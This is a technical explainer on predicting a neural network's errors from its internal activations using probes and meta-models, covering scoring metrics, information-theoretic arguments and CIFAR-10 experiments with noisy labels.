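# Predicting a neural network's errors from its internal activations

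## What a white-box error predictor is and how it is scored

A white-box error predictor is a model that estimates, from a neural network's internal activations, whether that network's output is wrong. The network being monitored is called the base model, and it can be an image classifier, a language model, or a robot's control policy. Its weights stay frozen. The error predictor, also called a meta-model, is a separate and usually much smaller model that learns from past cases with known answers. Such a predictor is useful when a warning can change what happens next. For example, a doctor can recheck a doubtful diagnosis, and a car can slow down when its pedestrian detector has probably failed.

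Most networks already attach a probability to their output, and a low probability suggests that the output may be wrong. Using internal activations is therefore only worthwhile if they contain information about errors that the output probabilities lack.

### The base model and its errors

A base model F turns an input x into an output y = F(x) by passing it through a chain of layers. Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, write the chain as F(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))…). The first layer computes x₁ = f₁(x), the second computes x₂ = f₂(x₁), and so on. Each result is a vector of numbers called the layer's activations, which papers on language models usually call its "hidden state". Near the end, a classifier produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities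 by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. A language model repeats this calculation for every token (a word or piece of a word) it adds to its answer.

The error label E is 1 when the output is wrong and 0 when it is right, as in *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (2021). In *MetaErr*, Totakura and Chakraborty (2026) instead use 1 for a correct prediction, which only reverses the direction of the score. They also suggest labels for tasks where outputs are not simply right or wrong, such as the absolute error when the base model predicts a quantity.

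Free-text answers need more careful labelling. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, grade each answer between 0 and 1 against a reference answer. A language model samples its answers at random, so it may answer the same question with "Paris" twice and "London" once. Each label therefore applies to a particular answer, not to the question.

### Training the predictor

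The general recipe is much the same for images and for text:

1. Freeze the base model.
2. Run it on labelled examples that played no part in its training.
3. For each example, record the activations at the chosen layers and the error label E.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts E from the activations. Logistic regression is a common choice: it takes a weighted sum of the activations and squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1.
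5. On a separate development set, choose the threshold above which a score counts as a warning.
6. Test the whole arrangement on fresh data.

Some white-box predictors record gradients in step 3, either with activations or instead of them. A gradient measures how much a small change in each weight would change the network's loss, the quantity that training reduces.

Step 2 needs held-out data because a network makes far fewer errors on its training examples than on new ones, and the predictor has to learn what errors on new examples look like. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. It reached 95.56% accuracy on the training images but only 65.96% on validation images. To keep the data separate, Chen and colleagues split the 50,000 training images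 of the ten-class CIFAR-10 collection into 30,000 for the base model, 10,000 for the predictor and 10,000 for tuning.

An accurate base model makes few errors on a small held-out set, which leaves the predictor little to learn from. Corbière and colleagues compared training with and without held-out data for a confidence network attached to the classifier's penultimate layer and trained to predict the probability the classifier gave to the true class. Training it on a held-out tenth of the data lowered its main error-detection score from 57% to 33% when the classifier was a small network for handwritten digits. On CIFAR-100, where errors were plentiful, the score barely changed. The number of errors in the held-out set therefore matters as well as the number of examples.

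### Three kinds of access

A white-box predictor reads the base model's activations or gradients, while an output-only predictor uses only the output probabilities or scores. The simplest output-only predictor, used in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), needs no training and treats a low maximum softmax probability as a sign of error. A trained output-only predictor can use the whole probability vector, including the gap between the two most likely classes.

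An external predictor uses only the base model's input and output, which it often passes through another network. Liu and colleagues feed the question and the base model's answer to an open-source language model, then fit their predictor on that second model's activations rather than the base model's. Totakura and Chakraborty give their predictor only the input image. It learns from a record of which images the base model got wrong, and the base model doesn't need to run at test time.

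Papers use "black-box" for both output-only and external predictors. Chen and colleagues apply the term to methods that use the output probabilities, while Totakura and Chakraborty apply it to a predictor that uses neither the base model's internal workings nor its probabilities. Liu and colleagues call probabilities and entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) "grey-box". *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, counts token probabilities as "white-box". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses "grey-box" for limited access to both log-probabilities and activations. A claim that "white-box beats black-box" may therefore describe a gain over the base model's own probabilities, or only a gain over a predictor without access to them.

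### Class probes and correctness probes

Many white-box predictors are built from probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to the activations of a layer. A class probe is trained to predict the correct class, and a correctness probe to predict whether the base model's output is right. Both are often called "linear probes", so readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

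Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced class probes to study a network's layers, not to predict its errors. They took the activations h of one layer and fitted softmax(Wh + b), where W is a matrix of learned weights and b a vector of learned offsets, to predict the true class. Training the probe does not change the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, the probe's error rate was 99% on the raw input, 94% after the first block of layers, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. The classes become easier to separate with a linear rule as depth increases, although the training objective applies directly only to the final layer.

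Alain and Bengio noted that one could fit probes to other labels, and correctness is one such label. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) defines the predictor as a classifier f that takes the hidden states h from a model processing question q and outputs f(h(q)), an estimate of whether the answer is correct. *LUMOS* (2026) uses a method typical of current work on language models. It takes the hidden state at the last token of a question and answer, fits a separate logistic regression at every layer, and keeps the layer that does best on a development set. It departs from strict error prediction because each question comes with a correct answer that the model need not have produced, so the probe judges supplied answers as well as the model's own.

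*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses both class probes and correctness probes. On multiple-choice questions, a class probe at the end of the prompt predicts the correct option, while another probe predicts the option the model will select. On mathematics problems, a correctness probe predicts whether a solution will be correct. In the main comparisons, it does so after 128 tokens of the solution.

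A class probe can help predict errors, but only indirectly. If the probe on a middle layer favours "deer" and the network's final output is "horse", the disagreement suggests an error but doesn't show whether the probe or the network is wrong. Turning such disagreements into an error score takes a further step, so Chen and colleagues pass the outputs of their class probes to another classifier trained on right and wrong predictions.

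### Scoring the ranking

An error predictor usually outputs a score that is higher when an error is more likely. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well it works, because a predictor that never flags an error is useless but still 95% accurate when the base model is wrong in 5% of cases.

The most common metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct outputs flagged by mistake, at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct output. For example, if two errors score 0.8 and 0.4 and three correct outputs score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of an error and a correct output. The error has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would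 give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a CIFAR-10 classifier gave its wrong predictions an average probability of 80%, but the highest softmax probability still reached an AUROC of 0.93 because correct predictions tended to have even higher probabilities. AUROC does not measure calibration, which is whether predictions with an error score of 0.3, for example, are wrong 30% of the time.

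*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting unfamiliar conditions in reinforcement learning, points out that AUROC also doesn't account for how common errors are. This matters to anyone who has to act on the warnings. If each correct output in the example occurred ten times, there would still be two errors but now thirty correct outputs. The errors would rank above the correct outputs in 50 of 60 pairs, so AUROC would stay at 0.83. But to catch both errors, a reviewer would now have to check twelve cases, ten of them false alarms.

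AUCPR (often written AUPR or AUPRC), the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects the difference. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are errors, and recall is the share of all errors that get flagged. A standard way to compute the area is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each error. In the five-case example, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, which average 0.83. With thirty correct outputs, they are 1 and 2/12, which average 0.58.

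The chance level of AUCPR moves too. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give it as the number of positives divided by the number of all cases, which for error prediction is simply the base model's error rate. A bare AUCPR therefore means little, and comparisons between base models can mislead, as *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) warns: the figure may rise because the predictor got better or because the base model got worse. The results of Hendrycks and Gimpel show the trap:

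| Image collection | Base model's error rate (chance AUCPR) | AUCPR for errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 43% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21% | 62% | 87% |

The predictor ranks errors above correct predictions less reliably on CIFAR-100, but its AUCPR is higher there because errors are four times as common.

It is a widespread belief that AUCPR is simply the better measure whenever positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 publications that make the claim, 167 of them without a citation, and argue that it is wrong. Their derivation sets a threshold t at the score of each error in turn and averages over these thresholds. Let FPR(t) be the share of correct outputs that score above t, S(t) the share of all cases that do, and r the error rate. Then:

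AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUCPR = 1 − (1 − r) × average of FPR(t)/S(t)

Dividing by S(t) gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking, where few cases lie. Swapping two neighbouring cases that are in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUCPR more near the top. AUCPR therefore suits rare errors when someone will check a short list of the most suspicious cases and false alarms would waste their time. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC if missed errors are the greater danger or if nobody has decided how to use the scores.

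### Handing cases to a person

Most of these predictors would be useful for choosing a short list of cases for a person to review. Suppose a base model handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong, an accuracy of 90%. A predictor scores all the cases, and the 100 with the highest scores, 40 of which are errors, go to a person. The base model keeps the other 900 cases, which include 60 errors, so its accuracy on them is 840/900, or 93.3%. If the 100 cases had been chosen at random, about 10 would have been errors and accuracy on the rest would have stayed at about 90%. If the person gets every reviewed case right, accuracy over all 1,000 cases rises to 94%.

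Precision and recall are both a modest 40% here, so most of the errors still get through. Whether the checks are worthwhile depends on how much 100 human checks cost and how much harm the 40 caught errors would have done, and the area under a curve measures neither.

Researchers often repeat the calculation for every possible share of cases kept. Corbière and colleagues plot the error rate among the kept cases as a "risk-coverage" curve, while Totakura and Chakraborty report the accuracy. Totakura and Chakraborty used a deliberately weak base model that classified 64% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. On the 70% of images that their predictor rated most likely to be classified correctly, the base model's accuracy was 91.5%, almost the most that a perfect ranking could achieve. Ranking by the plain softmax probability did nearly as well, reaching 90.9% on the same test with no extra model.

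## What theory says internal activations can add

A network's activations can contain information about its errors that its output probabilities lack, but they never contain more than the input does. Both results follow from a short argument in information theory. The argument does not establish how much extra information the activations contain or how much of it a small predictor can use.

### The information ordering

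Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a base model gets a share r of its cases wrong, the entropy of the error label E is

H(E) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r).

The entropy H(E), where E records whether an output is wrong, is 1 bit when half the outputs are wrong, 0.72 bits when a fifth are wrong, and 0 when the model is always right. The conditional entropy H(E|s) is the average uncertainty about E left after seeing a signal s.

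The layers up to h compute the activations h from the input x, and the later layers compute the output probabilities p from h. Anyone who has x and the frozen weights can therefore work out h, and anyone who has h can work out p. Extra information can't raise uncertainty on average, so

H(E|x) ≤ H(E|h) ≤ H(E|p).

The right-hand inequality is the argument for white-box predictors. A classifier may reduce a few thousand activations to ten probabilities, so many different activation vectors produce the same output. If errors are more common among some of those vectors than others, a predictor can distinguish them using h but not using p alone.

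The left-hand inequality limits the advantage a white-box predictor can have over an external one. An external predictor that receives the same input has at least as much information about errors as the activations contain. With unlimited data and computing power, it could learn to imitate the base model layer by layer. Any advantage of using activations must therefore come from making the information easier to extract. For a language model, x has to include the sampled answer as well as the question, because the error label applies to the answer.

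H(E|x) is often above zero. For example, if two patients have indistinguishable scans but only one is ill, a classifier must misjudge one of them, and nothing in the scans shows which.

### When the output probabilities are enough

The right-hand inequality can also be an equality. Suppose the output probabilities are exactly the true class probabilities given the activations, so that p_k = P(Y = k | h) for every class k, where Y is the correct class. The base model predicts the class with the highest probability, so its chance of being wrong is

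P(E = 1 | h) = 1 − max p_k.

No other score computed from h can rank errors better than this one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) use the same ideal for classifiers that may decline to answer in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, where the best confidence score ranks cases by the true probability that the prediction is correct. When the condition holds, the top probability already gives the best ranking possible from h, so a white-box predictor could match it but not beat it.

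The condition is much stronger than calibration. A calibrated model is right in 80% of the cases where its top probability is 0.8. The condition requires 80% accuracy within every group of those cases that the activations can distinguish.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier's top probability is 0.8 for each of 1,000 inputs, and its other probabilities don't help separate right predictions from wrong ones. A class probe on the intermediate layers predicts the same class as the output for 600 of these inputs and a different class for the other 400.

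| Intermediate layers and output | Inputs | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 600 | 540 | 60 | 90% |
| Disagree | 400 | 260 | 140 | 65% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 80% |

The model is perfectly calibrated at 0.8, but its top probability can't distinguish errors from correct answers among these inputs because it is the same for all of them. AUROC counts a tie as half a success, so the top probability gets an AUROC of 0.5.

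A flag that marks disagreement does better. Of the 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs of an error and a correct output, the flag marks only the error in 140 × 540 = 75,600 and marks both or neither in another 68,800. Counting each of those ties as half gives an AUROC of (75,600 + 34,400)/160,000, or about 0.69. The flag reduces the uncertainty about E from 0.722 to 0.655 bits. A reviewer who checked the 400 flagged inputs would find 140 errors, compared with about 80 in a random 400.

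Recalibration would not help here. The usual methods learn a curve that converts each stated probability into a more accurate one, and any such curve would give all 1,000 inputs the same new value. Rabanser and Papernot note that, in general, recalibration with a rising curve rarely changes the order of the cases, so it does little for a system that has to choose which predictions to accept. If the classifier had to choose 600 of the inputs to answer, it would be 80% accurate choosing at random and 90% accurate choosing the 600 unflagged inputs. A perfect ranking would make it 100% accurate, so the disagreement flag achieves half of the possible improvement over random choice.

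### Evidence from real networks

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study this problem under the name "grouping loss": cases with the same confidence score have different true probabilities of being right. They start from the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Its expected value splits into three parts:

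Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

The calibration loss measures how far the stated probabilities are from the average outcome at each score. The grouping loss measures how far the true probabilities of individual cases vary around that average, and the irreducible loss comes from outcomes that nobody could predict from the input. If the disagreement flag captured everything one could know about the 1,000 inputs, their Brier score of 0.16 would split into a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.015 and an irreducible loss of 0.145.

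Nobody knows the true probabilities for a real network, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated a lower bound. They sorted predictions into bins by top probability, then used a decision tree to split each bin into regions based on the penultimate layer's activations. They built the tree on one part of the data and compared the regions' accuracy on another. When accuracy differs between regions of the same bin, the activations contain information about errors that the top probability lacks.

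They applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and recalibration did not remove it. After recalibration had corrected the average, ConvNeXt Tiny was still strongly overconfident in one part of the activation space and underconfident in another. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet validation photographs.

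Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a similar result on text. They fine-tuned BART, a language model, to judge whether a question belonged to a given topic, using five of the ten topics in a Yahoo Answers dataset. They found grouping loss on the five topics left out of training and no evidence of it on the five used in training.

These results suggest that activations add most on unfamiliar inputs, at least when compared with the top probability alone. That comparison is weak because an output-only predictor can also use the remaining probabilities and the predicted class, which may account for some of the differences between regions. But a decision tree on one layer can miss information, so measuring no loss on familiar photographs doesn't prove that activations add nothing there.

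### Why output probabilities fall short

Internal activations h can help predict errors most directly when the network's miscalibration varies with h. For example, if a network is overconfident on paintings and underconfident on photographs, its activations may show which kind of image it has received, and an error predictor can then correct the network's confidence separately for each kind.

A network can also discard useful information before its last layer. Its probabilities may then be exactly right given the final activations but not given earlier ones. For example, the early layers of a digit classifier might encode whether an image is blurred, while the later layers keep only the features that help identify the digit. A predictor attached to an early layer could still use the blur to help predict errors.

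The condition can fail when the data change, even if the network learned its training distribution well. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) discusses this problem for cascades, in which one model answers the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a model that uses more compute. Probabilities that are reasonable for the training data may be poor estimates for the data the cascade later receives. A white-box predictor learns to correct this only if its own training data include data from the new conditions or similar ones.

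Random mistakes in the test labels raise H(E|x), the uncertainty that remains given the full input, so neither outputs nor activations can predict them. Mistakes in the training labels can distort the output probabilities. Suppose annotators in a two-class task swapped the labels of 30% of the training photographs from one camera. A network that fits those labels will give such photographs a top probability of about 0.7, although its predictions may all be right. If it gives 0.8 to difficult photographs from other cameras and gets 80% of them right, the top probability ranks the two groups in the wrong order. A predictor trained on clean labels could correct the order if the activations indicate which camera took the picture.

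Label noise also affects whether a warning is worth acting on. Jitkrittum and colleagues consider a group of inputs with random labels. Low confidence correctly indicates that the model is likely to err on these inputs, but passing them to the larger model wastes computation because it will do no better than chance.

The last cause is an objective that differs from being right, and it is the one that matters most for language models.

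### The argument about language models

Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect useful information in the hidden states of language models. They begin with an ordinary classifier that predicts a yes-or-no label Y from features X. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. The function that minimises its expected value is

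f*(X) = P(Y = 1 | X).

Once f*(X) is known, X provides no further information about Y, so the output is enough in this case. Liu and colleagues see this as the reason standard recalibration methods use only the predicted score.

The result depends on minimising over practically every possible function, and on using the expected loss over the whole data distribution instead of the loss on a finite sample. No trained network satisfies either condition exactly, so an image classifier can also fall short of the ideal.

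Liu and colleagues then consider a loss whose minimiser differs from the true probability. They show that for any such loss, there is some data distribution on which X contains information about Y that the output lacks. They argue that this applies to language models because developers train them to predict the next token across many kinds of text, not to estimate whether an answer is correct. The hidden states should therefore contain information about correctness that the output probabilities lack.

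The argument makes it plausible that activations contain extra information, but it doesn't prove that they do in any particular language model, because a result about some distribution may not hold for real questions and answers. Next-token training also uses cross-entropy, so the difference is more in the label than in the loss. A perfect next-token predictor would give a popular misconception a probability that matches how often people write it, so its probabilities would be misleading about whether the claim is true. Liu and colleagues did measure gains over output features, but those gains are empirical evidence, separate from the theoretical argument.

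*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect a model's outputs to be more informative about its errors. The paper measures confidence in an answer's meaning by sampling many answers to a question, grouping those that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and taking the fraction of answers in the largest group.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why this share could be calibrated. Suppose that when 70% of the samples agree on an answer, the answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every phrasing of that answer would then reduce the model's next-token loss. They prove that the share is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss. They also assume, with only partial theoretical support, that ordinary pretraining makes the adjustments that are easy to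 learn. The model has to make this adjustment from the first token onward, so calibration should appear when the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts to write.

The experiments largely fit this account. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, and sampled 50 answers per question. Nearly all the base models, which had only been pretrained, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many models trained further to follow instructions were overconfident. Direct Preference Optimization teaches a model to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs. Among three related 7-billion-parameter models, the one trained this way was much worse calibrated than the pretrained original or the version fine-tuned on example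 answers.

Writing out reasoning also made models poorly calibrated on mathematics. Pretrained models that reasoned step by step were usually underconfident, because the most common answer to an easy problem was almost always right but often had only a modest lead over the alternatives.

Next-token training alone therefore doesn't make outputs uninformative about correctness. The case for using activations is stronger for models with preference training, where the mechanism Nakkiran and colleagues describe no longer applies. Activations may still add information for a calibrated base model, since calibration is an average that can hide differences between groups, as it did for the 1,000 inputs.

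A probe can also require less computation, because it can use the activations from a single pass, while the confidence that Nakkiran and colleagues measured requires 50 answers to each question. In one test, they added a small set of trainable weights to pretrained Qwen2.5 models and trained the modified models to predict, from a question alone, how the model's sampled answers would be distributed. The models and answer styles for which this worked best also tended to be the best calibrated. At least in those cases, the model could estimate its spread of answers without writing them out. But the added weights changed the model's computation, so the test doesn't show that a simple probe on frozen activations could do the same.

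### Usable information

Entropy does not depend on how hard a signal is to interpret. An encrypted message contains the same information about its topic as the original text, but a reader without the key can use only the original. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce V-information, a measure that depends on the predictor as well as the signal.

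V stands for the family of predictors that one is allowed to use, such as all logistic regressions. The V-entropy H_V(E|s) is the lowest average value of −log₂ f(E|s) that any predictor f in the family can reach, where f(E|s) is the probability that f gives to the actual outcome after seeing s. The usable information in s about E is the reduction from the best result without s:

I_V(s → E) = H_V(E) − H_V(E|s).

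If V includes every possible function, this equals ordinary Shannon information, and the ordering of x, h and p holds. With a smaller family, the ordering can fail, because computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which adds no Shannon information but lets a limited reader interpret a message they couldn't interpret before.

A neural network's computation can make information about its errors easier to use. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs might fail when an animal's shape suggests one species and its fur suggests the other. Let a be 1 if the shape looks like a cat's and 0 if it looks like a dog's, and let b be the same for the fur. If all four combinations are equally common and the classifier fails exactly when a and b differ, the pair (a, b) determines E, whether the classifier makes an error. Yet a logistic regression on a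 and b can do no better than guess, because neither value on its own makes an error more likely, so the pair gives it 0 bits of usable information. If a unit in the network computes (a − b)², the same kind of regression can predict E from that number, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

A small predictor can do better with the activations h than with the raw input x, even though h contains no additional information, because it can use the computation the base model has already done. Another large network that reads x may do similar computation, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the base model's activations will predict its errors better than another model's activations would.

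Restricting the predictor can also make the outputs seem more useful for predicting errors than the activations that produce them. Suppose a classifier has a single logit z and predicts one class when z is positive and the other when z is negative. Errors are most common near z = 0. A logistic regression on z gives an error score that can only rise or only fall as z increases, so it can't peak near zero. The probability of the predicted class depends only on |z| and is lowest at z = 0, so it identifies the doubtful cases directly. A linear probe on the last layer may therefore predict errors less accurately than the softmax probability, even though the layer contains everything needed to compute that probability.

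### Conditional probing and added value

A direct contest between a probe on activations and a score based on outputs can thus miss useful information in the activations. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, address the same difficulty in research on what language models represent about grammar. The common method there was to subtract the performance of a probe on some baseline B from the performance of a probe on the activations:

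Perf(h) − Perf(B).

If h contains only information that B lacks, the result can be negative, although the two together would predict better than B does. Hewitt and colleagues instead give B to both probes:

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]).

The brackets mean that the probe receives both sets of numbers side by side. In the second probe, zeros replace the activations, and training a probe on B alone serves the same purpose. When Perf is the negative average log loss, the difference estimates the conditional V-information, which is the usable information in h beyond what the same family of predictors can get from B.

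In their own case study, they measured how well each of two layers of ELMo, an early language model, predicted a word's part of speech, using the model's context-free representation of the word as the baseline. Usable information fell from 0.20 bits in one layer to 0.16 in the next when measured by simple subtraction, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 with conditional probing. About half of the apparent decline came from information that the word itself already supplied.

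For error prediction, the target is E and B is the available output information. The added value of the activations is the difference between the two probes' scores. For the 1,000 inputs with a top probability of 0.8, this difference is 0.067 bits, or 0.19 when Perf is AUROC. If the inputs had varied in confidence and the top probability had reached an AUROC of 0.85, the disagreement flag would have looked worse, with an AUROC of 0.69. Conditional probing would still show whether adding the flag to the top probability raised the score.

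If B includes only the top probability, a probe may get credit for information that was present in the rest of the probability vector. B also has to be in a form the probes can use. A linear probe can't compute the top probability from raw logits, so the top probability should be among its inputs.

In theory the added value is never negative, because a probe can ignore the activations by setting their weights to zero. In practice, a probe with 4,000 activations and 200 examples of errors can fit chance patterns in its training data and do worse on new cases than a probe on outputs alone. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate of usable information becomes more accurate as the sample grows, with a margin of error that typically halves when the number of examples quadruples. The margin is wider for more flexible families of predictors, but a simpler family may miss a relationship that a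 flexible one would find.

### The size of the gain

None of these results predicts how large the added value will be. The Shannon gain H(E|p) − H(E|h) can be zero, and it can't exceed H(E|p), the uncertainty that the outputs leave. For a base model that is wrong in 5% of cases, the gain is at most 0.29 bits. A tighter upper limit would require H(E|x), which nobody can compute for natural images or text. The usable gain also depends on the family of predictors, the number of errors available for training and the strength of the output baseline. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested the same set of networks on ImageNet-R and on ordinary photographs, and found a substantial effect on the first and almost none on the second, although the same inequality applies to both.

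## Experiments on image classifiers with activations from every layer

Chen and colleagues measured how much internal activations help by training one error predictor on an image classifier's output probabilities and another on information from all its layers. The two predictors did equally well when the classifier had learned from clean labels, but the one that used all the layers did much better when many of the training labels were wrong.

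### A class probe on every layer

The base model was a ResNet, a stack of "residual units" that each add a correction to the previous unit's output. Trained on 30,000 CIFAR-10 images, it classified 90.4% of the test images correctly. The same design reportedly reaches 92.5% when trained on all 50,000, so setting data aside for the error predictor lowered accuracy by about two points.

Chen and colleagues then froze the network and used a separate set of 10,000 images to build the predictor:

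1. They fitted a class probe to the activations after each residual unit. The i-th probe gives a vector ŷᵢ of ten probabilities, one per class.
2. They joined the probe outputs end to end into one vector, [ŷ₁ ŷ₂ … ŷₙ]. With about 17 layers and ten classes, this comes to roughly 170 numbers per image.
3. They trained a classifier on these vectors to predict whether the base model's answer was right.

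The experiments tested logistic regression and gradient boosting for step 3. Gradient boosting builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of the trees before it. Unlike logistic regression, it can learn combinations, for example that a high probability for "deer" at a middle layer suggests an error only if the final output favours "horse".

The output-only predictors were the same two kinds of classifier but received only the ten final probabilities. The simplest baseline was the top softmax probability, with no further training.

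### Clean and noisy training labels

Chen and colleagues ran the experiment under three conditions. In the first, all labels were correct. In the second, they replaced the labels of a random 30% of the base model's training images with other classes, which lowered its test accuracy to 77.4%. In the third, they also corrupted 30% of the labels in the two sets used to train and tune the error predictor. The test labels were always clean. The AUROCs for detecting errors on the CIFAR-10 test images were:

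| Error predictor | All labels clean | Noisy labels for the base model only | Noisy labels for both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Output-only, logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Output-only, gradient boosting | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All probes, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| All probes, gradient boosting | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

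With clean labels, the probes did not improve on the top softmax probability. With noisy labels for both models, they raised AUROC by 0.14 over the top probability and by 0.08 over the best output-only predictor. The 0.08 gain is the fairer measure of what the layers contributed, because training on the outputs alone already gave a gain of 0.06 over the top probability.

The white-box predictor performed slightly worse with noisy labels than with clean ones. It outperformed the output probabilities because the noise degraded them far more.

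It may seem surprising that noise in the predictor's own training data made so little difference. When the base model is right, there is a 30% chance that a corrupted label makes it look wrong. When it is wrong, the corrupted label matches its answer only one time in 30. If p is the true probability of an error given the predictor's inputs, the probability that the training data record an error is therefore

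0.3 + ⅔p.

About half of the recorded errors were really correct predictions. But the expression rises with p, so a predictor that learns it perfectly ranks the cases in the same order as one trained on clean labels. Human annotators' mistakes are rarely this random and could distort the order.

### Unfamiliar images and the layers that mattered

Chen and colleagues also mixed the CIFAR-10 test images with the CIFAR-100 test images, which show none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The base model has to choose one of those classes, so it gets every CIFAR-100 image wrong. The error predictors had not trained on such images.

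As before, the boosted probes did better than the other predictors only when the labels were noisy. With clean labels, the top probability, the output-only predictors and the boosted probes all reached 0.89. With noisy labels for both models, the top probability scored 0.72, the boosted output-only predictor 0.77 and the boosted probes 0.84.

Suppose the threshold is set to accept 70% of the base model's correct predictions on CIFAR-10. With noisy labels for both models, 71% of the predictions accepted using the boosted probes in the mixed set were right, compared with 54% of those accepted using the top probability. These figures imply that roughly 1,900 of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 images were accepted with the probes and about 3,800 with the top probability.

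Chen and colleagues assessed the probes with a standard measure of how much each input contributes to a boosted model. With clean labels, the most important inputs were the scores of the two leading classes in the last two layers. The output probabilities contain much the same information, which is consistent with the lack of any gain.

When only the base model's labels were noisy, the predicted class's scores at layers 6, 8, 10 and 11 also ranked high. But when both sets of labels were noisy, the important inputs were the last two layers' scores for the three classes that the base model considered least likely. The AUROC was almost the same in both conditions, so these rankings don't suggest a single mechanism behind the gain.

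### Fresh class labels as a rival explanation

The two kinds of predictor learned from different labels. For each of the 10,000 images, the output-only predictor learned whether the base model was right, while the probes learned what the image showed. If the base model classified a deer as a horse, the label was "wrong" for the output-only predictor and "deer" for the probes. The probes are therefore new classifiers that use the base model's features but were trained on images the base model was not trained on. Some of the gain may come from adding a second classifier rather than from anything special about the base model's activations.

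This explanation is most plausible in the noisy conditions. Random label noise doesn't have to make a classifier less accurate. A deer photograph in the noisy set has a 70% chance of the label "deer" and only about a 3% chance of each other label. A network that learned these frequencies exactly would still choose the right class, and its top probability would rank the cases properly. The drop from 90.4% to 77.4% accuracy suggests that the ResNet memorised many of the wrong labels. A linear probe trained on other images can recover the correct class for some images that the final layers then get wrong.

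The third condition doesn't rule this out. The probes in that condition also learned from noisy labels, but the label errors were random too, and a linear classifier trained on thousands of images largely averages out such errors.

A more informative control would be to train an independent network on the same 10,000 images and give its class probabilities to the output-only predictor. If this closed the gap, the fresh labels would explain the gain. Chen and colleagues didn't run this control. Their experiment shows that extra labelled images can greatly improve error prediction when a network's training data is badly mislabelled, but it doesn't separate the value of those labels from that of the activations.

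Chen and colleagues trained the probes and the final predictor on the same 10,000 images, so the predictor learned from probe outputs that were probably more accurate than they would be on new images. This might be why logistic regression on the probes scored only 0.88 with clean labels, below the plain softmax probability. Chen and colleagues looked for a cause of the low score but did not find one. They also tried probes with a hidden layer of 100 units, which classified images more accurately from many of the early layers but did not improve the error predictor.

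### Disagreement between layers

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) trained the internal classifiers in *Shallow-Deep Networks* on the base model's own training set, so they needed no fresh labels. They attached six classifiers to each network, at points between 15% and 90% of the way through its computation. In the version relevant here, they froze the original weights, so the network's predictions did not change.

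They found that networks often "overthink", meaning that an internal classifier gets the right answer but the final layer gets it wrong. Their main example was VGG-16, an image classifier, tested on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The network misclassified 41% of the test images. At least one of the six internal classifiers was right on nearly two-fifths of those errors, or 16% of all the test images.

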